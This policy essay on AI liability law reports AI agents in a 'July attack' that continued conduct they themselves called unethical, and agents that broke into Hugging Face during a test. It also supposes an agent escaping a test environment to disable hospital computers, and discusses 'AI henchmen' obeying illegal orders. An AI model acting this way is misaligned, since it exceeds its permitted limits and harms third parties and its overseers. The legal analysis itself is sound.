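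"Law-Following AI" argues that developers should design agents to refuse illegal orders, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. It warns of "AI henchmen", agents that do whatever their users want, legal or not. A corrupt official who wants to spy on opponents today usually needs help from subordinates, some of whom may refuse because they fear prison or think it is wrong. With obedient AI agents, the official would no longer need those subordinates.

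Earlier proposals of this kind usually required programmers to translate laws into code. O'Keefe and his co-authors think this is no longer necessary, because current models can read statutes and reason about them in ordinary language.

The proposal avoids much of the trouble with suing an AI system. An agent would not need assets, because the people responsible for it would still pay the victims. Fines would not be needed to deter it if its developer had trained it to obey the law and a regulator had checked this before anyone used it for dangerous work. A legislature would not have to decide whether AI systems deserve rights. The proposal also fits Ramakrishnan's first repair, since an agent's violation of its duty would show which behavior its developer should have taken care to prevent.

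Some of the difficulties are familiar from human law. Statutes conflict, lawyers disagree about what they mean, and an agent that obeyed every minor rule might be nearly useless. O'Keefe and his co-authors therefore focus on core rules, such as important parts of criminal and constitutional law. In countries with oppressive laws, strict obedience could do harm.

In the July attack, some of the agents described their conduct as unethical and carried on anyway, which suggests that a model can recognize a rule without following it. A developer can test whether its training has worked only by giving a model chances to break the rule, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. A duty on agents would therefore have to come with a duty on developers to run such tests safely.

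## Does leaving advanced AI out make the law more predictable and fairer?

Leaving advanced AI out of liability law would make the outcomes of ordinary claims a little easier to predict, but the rule for the largest harms would stay unsettled until after a disaster. If the law barred claims over those harms, most of the cost would shift from the developer's owners to victims and taxpayers.

### Ordinary claims are easier to predict

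Courts and insurers both learn from similar cases. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. Lior recounts that the airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Other companies now know that this defense will probably fail. Lior expects insurers to learn similarly, because they can calculate accurate premiums once they have data on familiar AI risks.

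Suppose an insurer expects 400 claims a year over bad chatbot advice, each costing $50,000. It expects to pay $20 million in total, and if the claims are independent, the actual total will usually be within about $1 million of that. Now suppose the insurer must also cover a $1 billion catastrophe. An actuary who puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 a year would add $1 million to the premium. One who puts it at 1 in 100,000 would add $10,000, and there are no past cases to show which estimate is better.

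There is a real case for a law that covers only the kinds of harm courts have already seen. Developers would know their duties, lawyers could cite precedents, and insurers could price the claims. But most of these benefits are possible without excluding new kinds of harm. An insurer can leave catastrophes out of its policies without any change in the law, as many already do, and a court can follow the Air Canada decision whatever rule applies to escaped AI agents.

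An express bar on catastrophic claims would give developers more certainty, because they would know that they owed nothing above the threshold. It would make the law less predictable for victims. If the threshold were 100 serious injuries, as in Illinois's SB 3444, someone could have a valid claim when 60 people were ill and lose it months later when the hundredth fell ill.

### Rules and standards

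Economists distinguish rules from standards. A rule tells people in advance what to do, such as testing every model on a published list of dangerous tasks. A standard, such as reasonable care, leaves a court to decide afterwards what someone should have done. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow explained that a rule takes more effort to write but less to use, so it is more likely to be worth writing if it will govern many decisions.

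Whether a detailed rule is worth writing instead of a standard depends on how often people make the decisions it governs. Developers decide how to test and secure their models all the time, so a rule could be worthwhile even though catastrophes are rare. Suppose a detailed testing rule would cost $20 million to write and would save developers $2 million in legal advice on each release. It would pay for itself after ten releases, which would take four months if the industry released 30 frontier models a year.

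If new capabilities made the tests obsolete after three months, the rule would cost more than it saved. A precise rule can also be wrong from the start. In *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), the Supreme Court said that a driver who could not otherwise tell whether a train was coming had to get out and look. Seven years later, in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway*, it limited this rule because getting out could be useless or even dangerous. A train might arrive while the driver was walking back to his car.

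This suggests setting fixed rules for precautions that developers will need whatever the next model can do, such as securing test environments and keeping records, and a standard for other precautions. It doesn't suggest leaving advanced AI out of the law. If a legislature says nothing about catastrophic harm, the general duty of care still applies, but courts have no guidance on what it requires.

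Abraham and Sharkey reject a single liability rule for all AI, but acknowledge that tort law has moved the other way over several centuries, from many special rules toward a nearly uniform standard of care. They think it would usually be unworkable to treat all AI as a product or all of it as a service, or to give all of it an immunity like the one websites have for their users' posts. But they leave open whether courts can apply several different rules to what can look like a single subject.

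A uniform rule is easier to state, but how it will apply is not necessarily easier to predict. "Take reasonable care" applies both to a tax chatbot and to an agent that can attack a power grid, but a lawyer can say much less about what it requires for the agent. With separate rules, the uncertainty is about which one applies. That is easy to tell if a model gives bad tax advice one day and breaks into a bank the next, but harder if it breaks into the bank because a customer asked it to find a missing tax form.

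### Writing the rule after the disaster

If nobody settles the rule in advance, a court or legislature will have to settle it after a catastrophe, and may apply it to decisions developers have already made. American courts normally apply a new common-law rule to the case that produced it. The drug companies in *Sindell*, for example, had sold DES years before California's Supreme Court introduced market share liability.

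The Constitution forbids retroactive criminal punishment, but Congress has more freedom with civil liability. Courts presume that a statute covers only future conduct unless Congress clearly says otherwise. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining* (1976), the Supreme Court let Congress make coal companies pay benefits to sick miners who had left the industry before the law existed. But in *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), the Court held that a 1992 law could not make a company pay for the health care of retired miners it had last employed in the 1960s.

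A law passed after a disaster could also protect developers. Eleven days after the September 11, 2001 attacks, President Bush signed a law that limited the airlines' liability to their insurance coverage and created a compensation fund, which paid victims about $7 billion. A developer deciding how much to spend on security can't know whether a catastrophe would bankrupt it or Congress would rescue it. Insurers have the same problem, because they can't collect a premium today for a liability that Congress creates later.

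Retroactive liability is less unfair to developers that had some warning. Many developers have promised governments that they will guard against models that commit fraud and similar wrongs. Ramakrishnan argues that courts could hold them to these promises. Estoppel, the usual doctrine, protects people who relied on a promise, and victims could rarely show that they had. But governments sought the promises partly to protect potential victims, and might have regulated sooner if developers had not made them. He admits that enforcing the promises on this basis would extend the doctrine.

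### Judging old decisions in hindsight

Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification of AI systems, objects that tort law sets the standard of care only after someone is hurt, and that the judges and juries who set it are not experts. It points to the difficulty facing a juror who must decide whether a company chose reasonable safety tests ten years earlier. By then, the verdict may give companies little guidance on what to do next. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025), Dean Ball, a fellow at Fathom, criticizes the "casino dynamics" of tort suits, in which a lucky few win large settlements, and warns that legal limits on liability tend to erode.

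There is good evidence that hindsight distorts judgments about whether someone took reasonable care. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24 percent said yes. They told another group that a flood had occurred, and 57 percent of them found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. Warning people about hindsight bias made no significant difference.

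But excluding advanced AI only postpones the decision about liability until after a worse accident, when a jury or legislature will probably be under more pressure to blame someone. Jurors can also judge a company's decisions without knowing what later models could do, because they can rely on evidence of what the company knew and did at the time. The complaint in the *Raine* suit, for example, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week.

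Judges can dismiss weak cases early by ruling that the developer owed no duty or that no reasonable jury could find it careless. Ramakrishnan thinks they may often need to do this when claims would discourage widely useful features. Each ruling also gives developers a clearer idea of what the standard requires.

Lack of expertise is a harder problem, but it can hurt victims as well as developers. Ramakrishnan observes that many independent experts used to work at frontier companies. These experts may still own shares in those companies, and they depend on the companies for access to models. A victim might struggle to find anyone willing to explain the evidence to a jury.

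Ball would give developers more certainty by letting private experts set the standard in advance. *Liability for misuse of models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarizes his proposal. Private bodies licensed by the government would audit developers once a year. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over other people's misuse of their models. They would lose this protection if they were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

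In his essay, Ball also proposes that AI systems negotiate contracts between developers and their business customers. The contracts would divide the risk in advance, and developers would receive a shield from tort claims in return. A florist might get more generous terms than a hospital. He says this system probably would not cover catastrophic risks on its own. One of his readers objected that injured third parties often have no contract with the developer. Ball suggests that the contracts could provide compensation for them, but they would have had no say in the terms.

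### Two victims

Two hypothetical people, Ana and Ben, each suffer a $1 million injury. Ana follows a chatbot's bad advice about her medication. Ben is one of 10,000 patients hurt when an AI agent escapes from a developer's test environment and disables hospital computers. The legislature has made developers strictly liable for injuries caused by AI products they have sold but has said nothing about unreleased models.

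Ana must prove that the advice caused her injury, but not that the developer was careless. Ben must prove both, although he never used the model and had no chance to avoid the risk. The law treats them differently because the legislature was thinking about chatbots when it wrote it, but that doesn't justify the difference.

Now suppose the legislature had barred all claims over catastrophes. The developer has $5 billion in assets, and Ana and other people with ordinary claims have $50 million in losses. The table excludes insurance and legal costs and is based on the assumption that all claimants receive the same share of their losses in a bankruptcy.

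| Who receives the developer's $5 billion? | If the law allows catastrophic claims | If the law bars them |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and other ordinary claimants, with $50 million in losses | $25 million | $50 million |
| Ben and other catastrophe victims, with $10 billion in losses | $4.975 billion | $0 |
| The developer's owners | $0 | $4.95 billion |

The bar helps Ana, who would otherwise recover only half her loss, but nearly all the money that Ben and the other patients lose goes to the developer's owners. A legislature could protect Ana much more cheaply by giving ordinary claimants priority in bankruptcy, which would cost the catastrophe victims only $25 million.

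Someone still has to bear Ben's loss. His health insurer may pay for treatment, his family may care for him, and public programs may cover some of the rest. If he has little insurance, he will bear more of it himself. Congress could create a fund, as it did after the September 11 attacks in 2001, but it did not create a comparable one for the families of people killed in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing.

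In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), sparks from a steam-powered traction engine set fire to a haystack. An English judge held the engine's owner liable, writing that "the loss ought not to be borne by the community or the injured person." Ramakrishnan cites the case to illustrate the view that those who carry out an activity should pay for all the harm it causes. His objection about benefits that developers do not collect hardly applies to Ben, because a developer who fails to secure a test environment provides no such benefit by doing so.

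### Paying for a catastrophe that did not happen

Ben's claim is strong under the theory of corrective justice, which goes back to Aristotle. On this theory, tort law exists to repair a wrong one person has done to another. The developer owes Ben compensation because it wronged him, and wronging 9,999 other people as well does not weaken his claim.

The same theory counts against the punitive damages Weil proposes. They would make a developer pay a few accident victims for a danger to everyone, so the award would no longer match the wrong done to those victims. The result would also depend heavily on luck. Suppose ten developers each create an uninsurable risk with an expected cost of $100 million, and each has a 10 percent chance of causing a small accident that leads to a lawsuit. All ten face the same expected cost beforehand, but on average one would pay $1 billion, ten times the expected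 cost of the risk it created, and the other nine would pay nothing.

One could reply that creating a serious risk is wrong even if no harm follows. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still done something wrong. But he has wronged everyone he endangered, which is another argument for a civil penalty. Under Trout's fee, each of the ten developers would pay $100 million in advance, so the amount would not depend on luck.

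### Costs for small developers

Small developers could fairly complain if the law made them pay for dangers that frontier companies create. Suppose one frontier company creates $100 million of expected catastrophic harm a year, and nine small developers create $100,000 each. If all ten paid equally into a compensation pool, each would owe about $10.1 million, around 100 times the expected harm from a small developer. An insurer that could not tell them apart would also charge them equally.

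Fixed costs also take up a larger share of a small company's budget. A $2 million audit would use 20 percent of a $10 million budget but 0.02 percent of a $10 billion one.

Size is a poor measure of danger, which is a problem for the simplest solution, exempting small companies. A few people with modest technical skill can download a powerful model and remove its safeguards. A threshold based on what the model can do would still cover them while exempting most small developers. Ball suggests instead that following industry best practices should protect a developer from liability, but that a startup with its own approach to safety could ignore those practices and rely on its liability insurance. That might work for ordinary accidents, but the startup probably couldn't buy enough insurance for a catastrophe.

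### When the risk is gigantic

Ramakrishnan thinks ideas about justice between the two parties are central to how tort law works, but he mostly sets them aside when choosing a rule for frontier AI. One reason is the importance of preventing gigantic harms. Another is that courts and ordinary people disagree about when justice requires proof of fault, so justice doesn't settle the choice between negligence and strict liability. Finally, even someone who cares only about individual rights could object to a rule that harms third parties, for example by keeping a useful defensive tool off the market.

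Ramakrishnan does not always put the public benefit first, however. Some scholars want to require victims of malfunctions to prove carelessness, because their lawyers would then uncover information that helps the public. Ramakrishnan replies that it is arguably wrong to put this burden on a victim who very probably has a good claim. He distinguishes this from denying compensation when paying it would suppress an activity that benefits other people.

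Ramakrishnan is right that prevention should be the main concern when legislators choose a rule before a disaster, because even a small reduction in the chance of a million deaths matters a great deal. But once a disaster has happened, its victims have as strong a claim to compensation as anyone else. Legislators can use safety rules or advance fees to prevent disasters and still let victims sue.

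The conflict is harder to avoid if liability has to both encourage care and compensate victims. When a developer could not pay for the worst harm, a negligence rule sometimes leads it to take more care than strict liability would. But if the developer takes reasonable care and a disaster happens anyway, the victims get nothing under negligence. Insurance that pays regardless of fault could compensate them, if insurers were willing to sell it.

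### People not yet born

Some of the people a catastrophe would harm don't exist yet. They are hard to fit into corrective justice, which requires a particular person whom the defendant has wronged. American courts generally let children sue over injuries they suffered in the womb, but they are more cautious about injuries caused before conception. In *Enright v. Eli Lilly* (1991), New York's highest court rejected a claim for a girl whose disabilities allegedly resulted from her grandmother's use of DES. The judges worried that liability to later generations would have no manageable limit.

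The philosopher Derek Parfit identified a deeper difficulty, now called the non-identity problem. A major disaster would change when people meet and have children. Someone born afterward might never have existed without the disaster, so it is hard to say it made her worse off. Extinction is harder still for corrective justice, because the people who would otherwise have been born would never exist.

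Prevention doesn't require a plaintiff, so a legislature that focuses on it can consider harm to future people. The law also has ways to represent people who cannot yet speak for themselves. When an American asbestos company goes bankrupt and sets up a trust to pay victims, the court can appoint a representative for people who have not yet fallen ill, so that current victims don't take all the money. In *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), the Philippine Supreme Court let children challenge logging licenses on behalf of unborn generations.

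A legislature could appoint a similar guardian to challenge dangerous AI releases. The guardian would have to decide how much weight to give to future lives, and the positive values Johnson discusses for the loss from extinction differ by a factor of billions. Excluding advanced AI from liability would take little legal recourse away from most future people, who would rarely have a claim anyway, but it could harm them far more by making developers less careful.

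### Three designs compared

The table assumes that the separate tier applies above a published capability threshold, covers only catastrophic harm, and requires developers to carry insurance. Ordinary injuries would remain under existing law.

| Design | Predictability | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude catastrophic harm | High for ordinary claims, because courts and insurers see many of them. Low for catastrophes, because a court or legislature may write the rule afterwards and apply it to past decisions. | Good for Ana, who does not have to share the developer's assets with thousands of others. Poor for Ben, who bears the loss himself or depends on public help. |
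| Include it under one rule for all AI | Moderate, because developers know that they can be liable but not what reasonable care requires for the most capable systems. | Better for Ben, who has the same rights as Ana, though the developer may be unable to pay either in full. Small developers may overpay if insurers cannot tell them apart from frontier companies. |
| Create a separate tier for advanced AI | Fairly high if lawmakers keep the threshold up to date, because developers know their duties in advance. Lower near the threshold, where the parties will dispute which rule applies. | Best for Ben if the insurance exists, because he has a source of payment beyond the developer's assets. Most small developers avoid the cost, but victims of a model just below the threshold lose the extra protection. |
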